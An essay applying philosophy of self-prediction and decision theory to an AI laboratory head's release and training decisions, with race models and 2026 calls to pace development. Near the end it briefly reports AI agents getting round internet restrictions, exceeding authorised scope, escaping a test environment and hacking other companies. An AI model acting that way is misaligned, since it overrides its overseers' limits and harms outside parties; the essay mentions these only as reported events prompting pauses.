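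If the reporter asks the head how likely she is to release the model, she will start thinking about the test results and the patients waiting for drugs. Liu and Price conclude that the evidential autonomy thesis is too weak. It permits her to ignore her record, but they think her record doesn't count while she deliberates, because she is no longer engaged in the kind of enquiry where it would. This seems too strict, since a head can notice while deliberating that she is talking herself into a release just as she did last year, and that may be why she reads the tests again. In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes the crowding-out thesis as a ban on taking such evidence into account, which would still let the head have a credence about what she will choose.

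### How a missing credence spreads

Hájek warns that if a person has no credence about her own choice, she will lack many other credences as well. For the head, one of these is the overall probability of catastrophe, P(C). Anyone who knows P(C), the 10% and the 4% can calculate her probability of release, P(R), so if she has no P(R), she can have no P(C) either. Even if she says only that the risk is below 7%, she implies that she is more likely to delay than to release.

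The same goes for anything she thinks is more likely given one act than given the other, such as a profit this year or an early launch by a competitor. The gap doesn't extend to matters the choice doesn't affect.

Hájek adds that the gaps break rules that many philosophers accept. Before deliberating, the head may be 70% sure that she will release the model. On the crowding-out thesis, she loses that credence when she starts to deliberate and gains a new one when she finishes. Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about the model or about her. Gaps also cause a problem for expected utility theory. Anyone should accept a free ticket that pays a million dollars if G is true, but the ticket has no expected utility if G has no probability.

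Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common and harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. A constable would mislead his superior by reporting that she is 75% sure, but no other number would be right either, and she will have a new one by teatime. The comparison suits a decision that takes an afternoon, but a laboratory may spend months deciding on a release. Meanwhile, an insurer or a minister may have to act on some overall figure.

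The head can give readers the 10% and the 4% and nothing more. These two figures include everything she knows about the model that is relevant to catastrophe, and each reader can combine them with his own estimate of what she will do.

A range of 4% to 10% follows from the same two figures, because P(R) must lie between 0 and 1. In a similar case described by Hájek, someone who is 90% sure that he will go on holiday somewhere has, at worst, a range of 0 to 90% for going to Italy. But readers will take the head's range for uncertainty about the technology. They may also settle on the midpoint, 7%, which is right only if she is equally likely to release and to delay. If she is unsure about the risks too, and puts them at 5–20% for release and 2–8% for delay, the range grows to 2–20%, and nobody can tell from it how much depends on her choice.

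Filling in an act credence gives the insurer a single number. For a person at a fork in a maze, Hájek suggests 50% for each path, and the same rule would give the head 7%. Her record is better evidence than an even split, and it leads to 8.2%. That figure is reasonable for someone who has to plan today, as long as she publishes the 70% with it. Otherwise readers will not know how to revise the 8.2% once she decides, or as she starts to lean towards delay.

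### Certain, but still up to her

Many people feel that someone who gives odds on her own choice is refusing to take responsibility for it. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), describes a friend who comes into some money and predicts that he will gamble it away. The friend agrees that other uses would be better, but says anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend is treating his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

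Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that nothing is wrong with the prediction itself. She distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. A tennis player's reason for predicting that she will lose is that her opponent is better, while her reason for deciding to lose is that losing would bring her some advantage. Even if she is sure she will lose, she has not yet decided to. But she can do both, and she can let one influence the other, for instance by throwing a match she expects to lose anyway in order to save her strength.

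Hieronymi then distinguishes two properties that people often confuse, whether an outcome is certain and whether it depends on one's decision. Suppose a patient has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing he decides will change that chance. He should take what Hieronymi calls the "fatalistic attitude", accepting that the outcome does not depend on his decisions and planning around it. By contrast, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner even though the marriage depends on her decision. It would be absurd for her to just wait for it to happen.

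An opponent could say that this woman is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A close friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement. She doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to, so she still has to decide. As she gradually does, she has even more reason to trust her friend.

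The laboratory head might have a deputy who knows her that well and tells her that she will delay. According to the weak thesis, once she believes the deputy, releasing the model is no longer an option for her. Hieronymi answers, and Hájek agrees, that she is still able to release it. Few heads have a deputy whose word could make them certain, but if certainty is compatible with deliberation, a credence of 70% must be too.

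If the head treated the risk of catastrophe like the genetic condition, she would make the wrong choice. Suppose she hears the observer's 8.2% and uses it for both options. Release then scores 0.918 × 10 − 0.082 × 100 = 0.98, and delay scores 0.918 × 7 − 0.082 × 100 = −1.77, so she releases the model. If she uses any single risk c below 100% for both options, release scores 3 × (1 − c) higher, because the catastrophe counts equally against both and only the drawbacks of delay are left to compare. With the right figures, 10% for release and 4% for delay, delay scores 3.72 higher.

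She faces a risk of at least 4% whichever act she chooses, and it makes sense to plan for that part of the risk, for example by agreeing on emergency procedures with the government. The other six percentage points depend on what she decides.

### An outsider's 8.2%

The head can tell the reporter that she hasn't decided, and that the risk is 10% if she releases the model and 4% if she delays. She can add that an outsider who knows her record might put release at 70% and the overall risk at 8.2%. If Hájek is right, she may adopt those figures as her own, and if Levi is right, she may only report them as the outsider's, but the reporter hears the same numbers either way. She can't coherently say that her own overall figure is 8.2% and that she has no view about how likely she is to release.

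Hájek also points out that people should normally adopt the probabilities of anyone they regard as an expert, as they do with weather forecasters. If the observer has predicted the head's past decisions well, she has some reason to take the 8.2% seriously. The best way to use it is to separate his estimates of the risks from his prediction of her choice. If he thinks that release carries a risk of 15%, and she thinks it carries 10%, he may know something about the model that she doesn't, and she should find out what it is before she chooses. His 70% probability that she will release the model is evidence about her. It may be a sign that commercial pressure affects her more than she realised, but it isn't a reason to release the model.

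She may also react to the forecast itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man who tries to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine says he will do. If he always succeeds, no forecast that he sees can be accurate, even if the machine has all the information it could use. The head is unlikely to be so contrary, but a published 70% might embarrass her into delaying. The risk would then be 4%, although 8.2% could have been a fair estimate before she read the forecast. An observer who expects her to read his forecast should therefore estimate how likely she is to release the model after reading it.

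## Forecasting your own later decisions

The dispute over act credences is only about present choices, and both sides accept that the laboratory head can estimate in March what she will decide in June. Ramsey made this point in a footnote that Liu and Price quote. He said a person can ask of her own future conduct "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but "only by dissociating one's future self", which means viewing her later self much as she would view someone else. Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis also applies only to present choices.

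White explains in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* why Spohn's and Levi's argument doesn't extend to later choices. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. If you treat that as a reason to get up, and do get up, the prediction was wrong and you no longer have that reason. But suppose you are wondering whether to ring your mother on Mother's Day, and you know from experience that you will say something cruel during the call. Deciding to ring doesn't settle what you will say, so the prediction still holds after you decide to ring, and you can use it in deciding.

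Whether you should use it is more controversial, and for a laboratory the answer can change what it ought to do.

### Starting a training run

Suppose the head must decide in March whether to start training a new model. If she does, she will have to decide about its release a year later, when investors will be pressing her to release it hastily, with little testing. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% if she never starts, because other developers' models are dangerous too. If she starts, she puts the risk at 2% with a careful release, since a well-tested model would help defend against the others, and 12% with a hasty one. For now, assume she cares only about this risk.

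If she treats a careful release as something she can choose today, she should start, because 2% is less than 3%. But her record under pressure suggests a 40% chance that she will be hasty. The risk of starting is then

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 1.2% + 4.8% = 6%,

which is twice the risk of not starting. Each extra percentage point on the chance of haste adds a tenth of a point to the risk, so starting is the safer choice only if that chance is below 10%.

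She may be able to get the chance of haste below 10%. Suppose she can give an outside body the legal power to block the release until testing is complete, and this cuts the chance to 5%. The risk of starting falls to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%, so she should start after all.

| How she treats the later release | Chance of haste | Risk if she starts | Safer choice (not starting: 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
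| As something she can choose now | 0% | 2% | Start |
| As something to forecast | 40% | 6% | Don't start |
| As something to forecast, after binding herself | 5% | 2.5% | Start |

The first and third rows recommend the same act, but only in the third has she done anything to make a careful release likely.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about cases with this structure. In the best-known one, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees and then doesn't write them, the student will get no job. He could write them, but if he agrees, he won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019)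 credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978, though people often associate the case with a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter.

Possibilists think he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts he can perform. Actualists think he should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. A possibilist would tell the laboratory head to start the run and release carefully, while an actualist would want to know what she will actually do.

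The main objection to possibilism is that it can require someone to take the first step towards the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, but also a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write them. Advice is harder for them to explain, because a friend who knows the professor well would surely tell him to decline. Some possibilists accept this and say that the friend should give false advice, as one might tell a child to turn left when he ought to turn right, if he always does the opposite of what he's told.

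Possibilists object that actualism excuses people from duties because of their bad character. The professor escapes the duty to help only because he is unreliable. In a harsher example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted part of the possibilists' case. They separated the question of how to value an option from the question of which options to compare, as a passage in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) makes clear. The professor ought to decline if we compare agreeing with declining, but he ought to agree and write if we compare whole courses of action. He can't do both, which looks like a contradiction. Jackson and Pargetter's answer, quoted in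 *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did agree and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after agreeing, so he would no longer have that reason to decline.

This is ingenious, but it doesn't tell someone who has to answer the student today which comparison to use. Smith's later view of ability is more useful. She held that a person is now able to do something later, in the sense that matters for morality, only if she would do it if she now wanted to. By that test, a careful release is not yet one of the head's options in March, because the head may sincerely want it then and still give in a year later. She can, however, hand over the power to block the release in March, and doing so brings a careful release much closer to being an option.

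These arguments usually assume that there is a fact about what the person would do. The *Probabilism* paper offers a solution for those who think freedom requires an open future. In any case, the head has only a 40% forecast, and so needs something like the version Jackson defended in 2014, in which each first step has an expected value based on the probabilities of what the person will do next. The 6% comes from this kind of calculation.

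### Choosing a plan and choosing a step

Decision theorists can set out the head's problem in two ways. In extensive form, it is a tree in which she makes one choice in March and another at release. In normal form, she chooses once from a list of complete strategies, such as "start, then release carefully". Many theorists treat the two forms as equivalent, but Levi argued that they cannot be if deliberation crowds out prediction.

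The training run illustrates his point. In the tree, the head is choosing in March only whether to start. The release comes later, so she may give haste a probability of 40%. On the list of strategies, the careful release is part of what she is choosing, so she has no probability for it, just as she has none for starting. She values the whole strategy at 2%, while the same technical facts give 6% in the tree. Levi also cared about this because Peter Hammond had used the equivalence of the two forms to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options, and Levi thought that people with conflicting values sometimes can't.

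Which form fits depends on whether anything she does in March determines what happens at release. A resolution she can drop next year doesn't, so the tree is the right description and she needs the forecast.

### The marathon

The philosopher Berislav Marušić has resisted such forecasts even for later choices. In his main example, which Vavova retells in *Deliberation and prediction*, someone is thinking of running a marathon. This would take months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she is going against her evidence. But if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova thinks much of life depends on resolutions like this, including marriage vows and giving up smoking, so it would be a serious loss if nobody could make them without being irrational or insincere.

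In a second version, the runner always keeps her resolutions, but the race assigns places by lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker would offer the same odds in both cases. The runner should treat them differently, because she can decide to keep training but not to win a lottery. According to Vavova, if she bets against herself in the first case as she would in the second, she mistakes something that is up to her for something that isn't, and may cause the failure she predicts.

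Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but still allows it, and she admits that she hasn't worked out how it does so. She does not conclude that the runner should ignore her record, since a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit will try without any support and fail. She sketches two possibilities. The runner might accept that her chance of success is 30% and yet be more than 30% confident, which breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or the runner might be 30% confident but regard that figure as resting on weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

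Neither would help the laboratory head much. On the first, starting would be the safer choice only if her freedom to be careful lowered the 40% to below 10%, and it is hard to see why it should lower it that much. On the second, she is less sure of the 40%, but if it is still her best estimate, the risk of starting is still 6%.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, propose that a person should use evidence of difficulty to choose her goals and means, not to predict what she will do. The runner considers whether a marathon is worth so much effort, and if it is, she joins a training group. If she then said "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", they think her view of the future would be incoherent. Her plan can depend on her avoiding injury, because an injured ankle is a reason not to run, but it can't depend on her still feeling like it, because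 wanting to stay in bed isn't a reason not to run. Similarly, the head's plan to release the model can depend on the test results, but her plan to be careful shouldn't depend on her staying patient.

This is good advice about what to intend, but it is harder to follow when the means are expensive. The runner can train alone, pay for the group, or pay much more for the group and a personal trainer. To choose sensibly, she needs some idea of how much each would improve her chances of running, which requires a prediction about herself. The head has the same difficulty in deciding whether to give up her control over release. The run is worth starting if a safeguard cuts the chance of haste from 40% to 5%, but not if it cuts it only to 30%. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that a 20% chance of failure prevents the runner from knowing that she will run, just as someone who often makes mistakes in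 arithmetic may not know the answer to a sum she got right. Anyone else who relies on the runner's decision, such as a sponsor or an insurer, would want to know the 20% figure as well.

White responds more directly to Marušić's charge of "epistemic evasion". Marušić argues that people who consult evidence about what they will do, when they could consider the reasons for doing it, treat the matter as if it were not up to them. White replies that a man who predicts he will be cruel to his mother on the phone is only saying that he can't settle the matter before the call. He can still accept that whatever he says will be his own choice and fault.

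A poor forecast also doesn't always mean giving up. White imagines a man who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in to confess, he will probably turn round and walk out. Perhaps he should go in anyway, because confessing matters a great deal and little is lost if he fails. The head's case is different because a hasty release is much worse than never starting.

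### When a record becomes an excuse

White thinks the expected-value approach still allows too much. In his example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, when it will impress some popular people. If he is right about himself, this is better than telling it later for no benefit. Yet he is plainly making excuses, unlike the man who emails his mother because he expects to be cruel on the telephone.

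White separates the two cases by comparing three courses of action. The head's best option is to start the run and release carefully, the second-best is not to start, and the worst is to start and release hastily. A person who expects to end up with the worst may choose the second-best, but only for reasons that don't also favour it over the best. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. The wish to spare his mother's feelings meets the constraint, since a kind telephone call would spare them even more. Pierre's wish to impress people violates it, because that wish was always a reason to tell the secret, and his duty not to betray his friend's trust outweighed it.

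The head passes if she declines to start because 3% is less than 6%. The careful release would have been safer still, so her reason doesn't count against the best course. If we let money matter to her, she can't also count the cost of the run as a reason not to start, because that cost also counts against the best course, starting and releasing carefully, which we assume is worth the money.

Now suppose she has started, and the day of release has come. She tells her board that she always gives in to investors in the end, so she may as well skip the remaining tests and collect the revenue. The same record justified caution a year earlier, in March, because it was evidence about a choice she could not yet make. Now that she can simply finish the tests, she is using it as an excuse.

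White is less sure about a related case. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, since she may well start again and they are expensive. This doesn't break his constraint, because saving money is compatible with quitting. But throwing the packet away would help her quit, and she keeps it to save money if she fails. A head who rejects an outside veto because it would get in her way if she later wanted to rush a release reasons like Patty. White leaves open whether this needs its own rule or whether Patty has just miscalculated. She may have, if throwing out a ten-dollar packet makes quitting even slightly more likely.

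### Promises to pause

The veto in the example binds the head because she can't take it back. Most laboratories' promises are policies that the company can rewrite. Suppose the head relies on such a policy instead, and that it cuts the chance of haste to 5% for as long as it stands. If there is a 20% chance that the company will drop it before the release, and dropping it returns the chance of haste to 40%, the overall chance of haste is

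0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 4% + 8% = 12%.

The risk of starting is then 3.2%, slightly more than the risk of not starting. The promise makes the run worth starting only if the chance of the company dropping that promise is below one in seven.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who used the old pledge to estimate the risk of a future training run should have allowed for the chance that Anthropic would drop it. Estimates based on the new policy should take this revision into account.

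Whether the revision was an excuse depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic came to think that pausing alone would not make anyone safer, it changed its mind about which course was best, so its case differs from Pierre's. If it expected to break the pledge under commercial pressure and dropped it early to keep the revenue, it did what Pierre did. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason it had, because a company with either motive could give the first explanation.

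OpenAI paused work on its models more than once in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models and said it had held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

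An observer who had put OpenAI's chance of a hasty release at 40% should lower that figure after three such decisions. But OpenAI made each of them after it had already found a problem. They are weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that has shown no obvious fault because nobody has tested it for long enough. Releasing a model like that is what the head fears. OpenAI also decides when it is confident enough to resume, so an estimate of how long the September pause will last is also a forecast of OpenAI's later choice.

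## Estimating an outcome that your group decides

The laboratory head took the behaviour of other companies for granted when she estimated 10% and 4%. If several companies are building similar models, much of the risk comes from decisions she doesn't make and has to forecast as an outsider would.

Suppose there are five laboratories, including hers. A careless laboratory adds a 3% chance of catastrophe, independent of the risk from the others, and a careful one adds nothing. She thinks each of the other four will be careful with probability 20%, so each adds 0.8 × 3% = 2.4% on average. The world avoids catastrophe only if it avoids one from every laboratory, so the chances of avoiding it multiply:

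If she is careful: P(C) = 1 − 0.976⁴ = 9.3%

If she is careless: P(C) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.976⁴ = 12.0%

Her causal share, the difference her own conduct makes, is 2.7 percentage points. It is slightly under 3 because another laboratory might cause a catastrophe anyway. An outside observer who gives her the same 20% chance of being careful as the others puts the risk at 11.4%, most of which is outside her control.

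### What her own care indicates

The five laboratories hire from the same universities, answer to similar investors and read the same research. If the head concludes from the evidence that care is worthwhile, the other four laboratories may be reaching the same conclusion. Suppose that learning she was careful would justify raising the probability of care at each of the others from 20% to 50%, while learning she was careless would leave it at 20%. The risk given that she is careful is then 1 − 0.985⁴ = 5.9%.

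| Her conduct | Chance that each of the others is careful | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20% | 12.0% |
| Careful, and this is no evidence about the others | 20% | 9.3% |
| Careful, and this is evidence about the others | 50% | 5.9% |

An insurer who learns that the head was careful should use 5.9%, because he wants the best forecast and doesn't mind where the information comes from. Once the head has chosen to be careful, she can also use 5.9% to know what to expect.

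Philosophers disagree about which figure she needs while she is still choosing. Causal decision theorists tell her to compare 12.0% with 9.3%, because her care can't change what the other heads were already going to do. Evidential decision theorists tell her to compare 12.0% with 5.9%, because she should prefer the act that would be the best news. The disagreement matters when taking care is fairly burdensome. If a catastrophe would lower her utility by 100 units and taking care would lower it by 4, care is well worth it if it reduces her expected loss from catastrophe by 6.1 units, but not if it reduces that loss by only 2.7.

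Even on the evidential view, 5.9% is probably too low for her. The insurer learns about the pressures on laboratories from her choice, but she already knows the pressures on her own laboratory, so she learns less from it. And if she chooses care only because it would be good news about her rivals, her choice is evidence only about rivals who reason in the same unusual way.

The 5.9% could also be the effect of her choice. If she announces her precautions before the others decide, and the announcement persuades them to follow, then all 6.1 points belong to her causal share. To find out, she has to ask what the others would see and how they would respond. How similar they are to her doesn't settle it. (People who read about a new law face the same split between what its adoption reveals and what it does.)

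### The voter's illusion

People easily mistake evidence about others for influence over them. Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested this on 315 undergraduates with an imaginary election in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, anonymous student notes with a warning not to rely on them, describes the set-up. Each participant imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties, 4 million supporters of each, and 4 million independent voters. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

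A single vote has the same causal effect in both stories. But in the second, a supporter who decides to vote can take this as a sign that like-minded supporters will vote too, and that the party will therefore win. More participants said they would vote after reading the second story. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. If so, they were wrong about what their vote could do and weren't following evidential decision theory, which doesn't require anyone to believe that their vote influences other people.

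In another experiment, Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The researchers told some that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance changed in whichever direction went with a long life, although keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't make anyone's heart healthier. This is stronger evidence than the election experiment, because it measured what people did rather than what they said they would do.

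Five laboratories also watch each other much more closely than 4 million strangers do, so a laboratory head who believes her care will influence the others may be right. But she should be able to explain how it would influence them.

### Racing and cutting corners

The 20% chance of care was an assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how competition determines how careful each team is. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a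 disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and all n teams choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

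1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en) and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

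With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these results:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
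| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The risk falls when teams care less about losing, and when μ is high, so that skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions it might otherwise have kept, and a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning.

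The model's assumptions make the percentages high, so the 80% should not be read as a forecast. A team can give up safety completely, and disaster is then certain. The risk also depends only on the winner's safety, whereas in the five-laboratory example every careless laboratory adds to it. The model is more useful for explaining why teams that all want to avoid a disaster still take risks. In the second row of the table, each team has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If all five took full precautions, each would have 0.2, five times as much. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.6 while the others stayed at 1 would win about 60% of the time and raise its own expected utility to 0.36. The teams therefore can't rely much on each other's promises to be careful unless they can check on each other.

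### If we stop, others will continue

One laboratory's restraint can lower the risk even if the others continue. In the example, the laboratory head thinks each of her rivals is 80% likely to be careless, but her own restraint still lowers the risk from 12.0% to 9.3% with their conduct unchanged. When someone asks why she doesn't slow down, she may well be right that others will continue if her laboratory stops, but she can't conclude from this that her restraint would achieve nothing.

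The conclusion does follow if someone takes her place. If she slows down and her engineers and customers move to a new company that wouldn't otherwise have existed and is as careless as hers would have been, the risk is 12.0% again. If the chance of this is only 50%, the risk is 10.6%, and her restraint achieves about half of what it otherwise would. If the new company is certain to appear and is worse, adding 5% instead of 3%, the risk rises to 13.8% and she would have done better to carry on. So she needs to estimate how much of her work others would take over and how carefully they would do it. Amodei's forecast that other countries would build the technology even if America banned it doesn't settle either question.

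If all five heads use the argument, each predicts that the other four will be careless, and each is careless. The risk is then 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1%. All five predictions come true, and each head can point to the other four as proof that she was right, though they were careless for the same reason as she was. If all five had been careful, the risk would have been zero. The five together can't use the argument at all, because there are no others left to continue. (It can return one level up, if a sixth laboratory in another country isn't part of the group.)

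This doesn't yet show that any one head has chosen badly. Suppose again that a catastrophe costs each of them 100 units and that care costs 4:

| | The other four are careful | The other four are careless |
|---|---|---|
| She is careful | −4 | −15.5 |
| She is careless | −3 | −14.1 |

The head does better by being careless in either column, yet all five would prefer −4 each to −14.1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real companies. In a true prisoner's dilemma, learning that her rivals were going to be careful wouldn't give the head a reason to be careful too, because she would still do better by being careless, and at less risk.

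The real position may be less bleak, because much of the cost of care comes from losing sales to careless rivals. Care should therefore cost less when everyone is careful. Say it costs 2 if the other four are careful and 5 if they are careless. The top row of the table becomes −2 and −16.5, and she should now do whatever the others do. If she expects the four to act alike, she should be careful when she is more than about 70% confident that they will be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here "others will continue" justifies carrying on only while people believe it, and a credible joint statement could be enough to change what everyone does, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the heads would also need penalties.

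### Deliberating as "we"

If the five heads meet and can bind all their companies, they are choosing between 0% and 14.1%. The crowding-out thesis then seems to apply to them as it does to one person. The observer's 11.4% helps them choose no more than the 8.2% helped a single head.

However, the group should set aside forecasts only about what it can settle at the meeting. Until the heads agree, none of them controls the other four, so each needs to forecast what the others will do before deciding what to offer. After they agree, some may break their word, as a laboratory may drop a pledge to pause. If each company keeps the agreement with probability 90%, the risk is 1.5%, which the heads should compare with 14.1%.

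In 2001, climate researchers disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to future greenhouse gas emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without probabilities, and that people with less expertise would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what societies choose to do, so scientists can't assign them probabilities as they do for physical systems they can measure repeatedly.

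Whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios depends on who is asking. An engineer designing a sea wall has no say in the world's emissions and needs a probability for how high the water will get, so Schneider is right about her. A conference of governments that could set the world's emissions should compare the scenarios, and it would be odd for the delegates to weight each one by how likely they are to choose it. A single government chooses its own emissions but has to forecast everyone else's. Grübler and Nakićenović's reply works for the conference, but people often forecast collective choices such as elections, which aren't repeated experiments either.

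Game theorists have often assumed that the players themselves can take the engineer's view. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a signal as long as the others follow theirs, as drivers do at a traffic light. His argument requires common knowledge that everyone is rational. It also requires a common prior, a single set of probabilities that all the players share for everything that might happen, including what each of them will do. Levi pointed out that if a player can't assign probabilities to her own choices while deliberating, she can't hold such a prior, because it includes those probabilities. He understood Rabinowicz to think that game theory could do without common priors, and replied that this might be true but still needed to be investigated.

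Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, avoids them by giving each player probabilities only for what the other players will do. Only a theorist watching from outside has the complete set. Each of the five heads would then have probabilities for the four laboratories other than their own, and only the theorist could assign the 11.4%, which requires all five. If Hájek is right, the heads can adopt that figure too, and Levi's objection to common priors fails.

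The heads may still disagree after talking. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about a probability once their opinions about it are common knowledge. Liu proves a more general version that requires people to rule out the same possibilities from the start, which he considers a very strong assumption. If one head is certain that the five will never all be careful, and another thinks they might be, the two can tell each other everything they believe and still disagree about whether an agreement is worth attempting.

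A signal like a traffic light wouldn't get the heads to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma either, because each would gain by ignoring the signal, but it could in the assurance game.

### Calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, employees of competing laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked the government to support an international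 effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

At present each laboratory can slow only itself and has to forecast what the rest will do. If companies and governments had reliable ways to check what the others were doing, they could together slow everyone down, and whether "others will continue" would be theirs to decide. Axios also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the hack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". His "we" could mean OpenAI or the whole industry. He could have made that choice for OpenAI that day, but nobody could yet make it for the industry.

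In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter made him more hopeful because of the impact it would have and because it showed that such a letter could get this much support. These are the two parts of the head's 6.1 points. The signatories were already worried before the letter, and the list of names only revealed this. But an employee who thought she was alone may speak up after seeing 1,200 names, and a laboratory head in an assurance game may become confident enough in her rivals to be careful. The letter is weaker evidence about what the companies will do, since most of the signatories don't decide when a model is released.

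Amodei went further in September 2026, in his first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Suppose the head in our example could get a similar response, so that her care made one rival 90% likely to be careful and left the other three at 20%. The risk would be 7.3% instead of 9.3%, and the additional two-point reduction would be part of her causal share because the rival was responding to her. Admitting evaluators doesn't commit a laboratory to slowing down, but it would make a promise to slow down easier to check.

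The race model gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they tell rival laboratories. Reporting only a laboratory's precautions makes it harder to cheat. If rivals also learn how capable its models are, the race may become more dangerous, as in the last row of the table of race results. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities makes trust harder to build. It may also be difficult to publish the precautions without revealing capabilities, since explaining why a model needs strong precautions usually requires describing what it can do.

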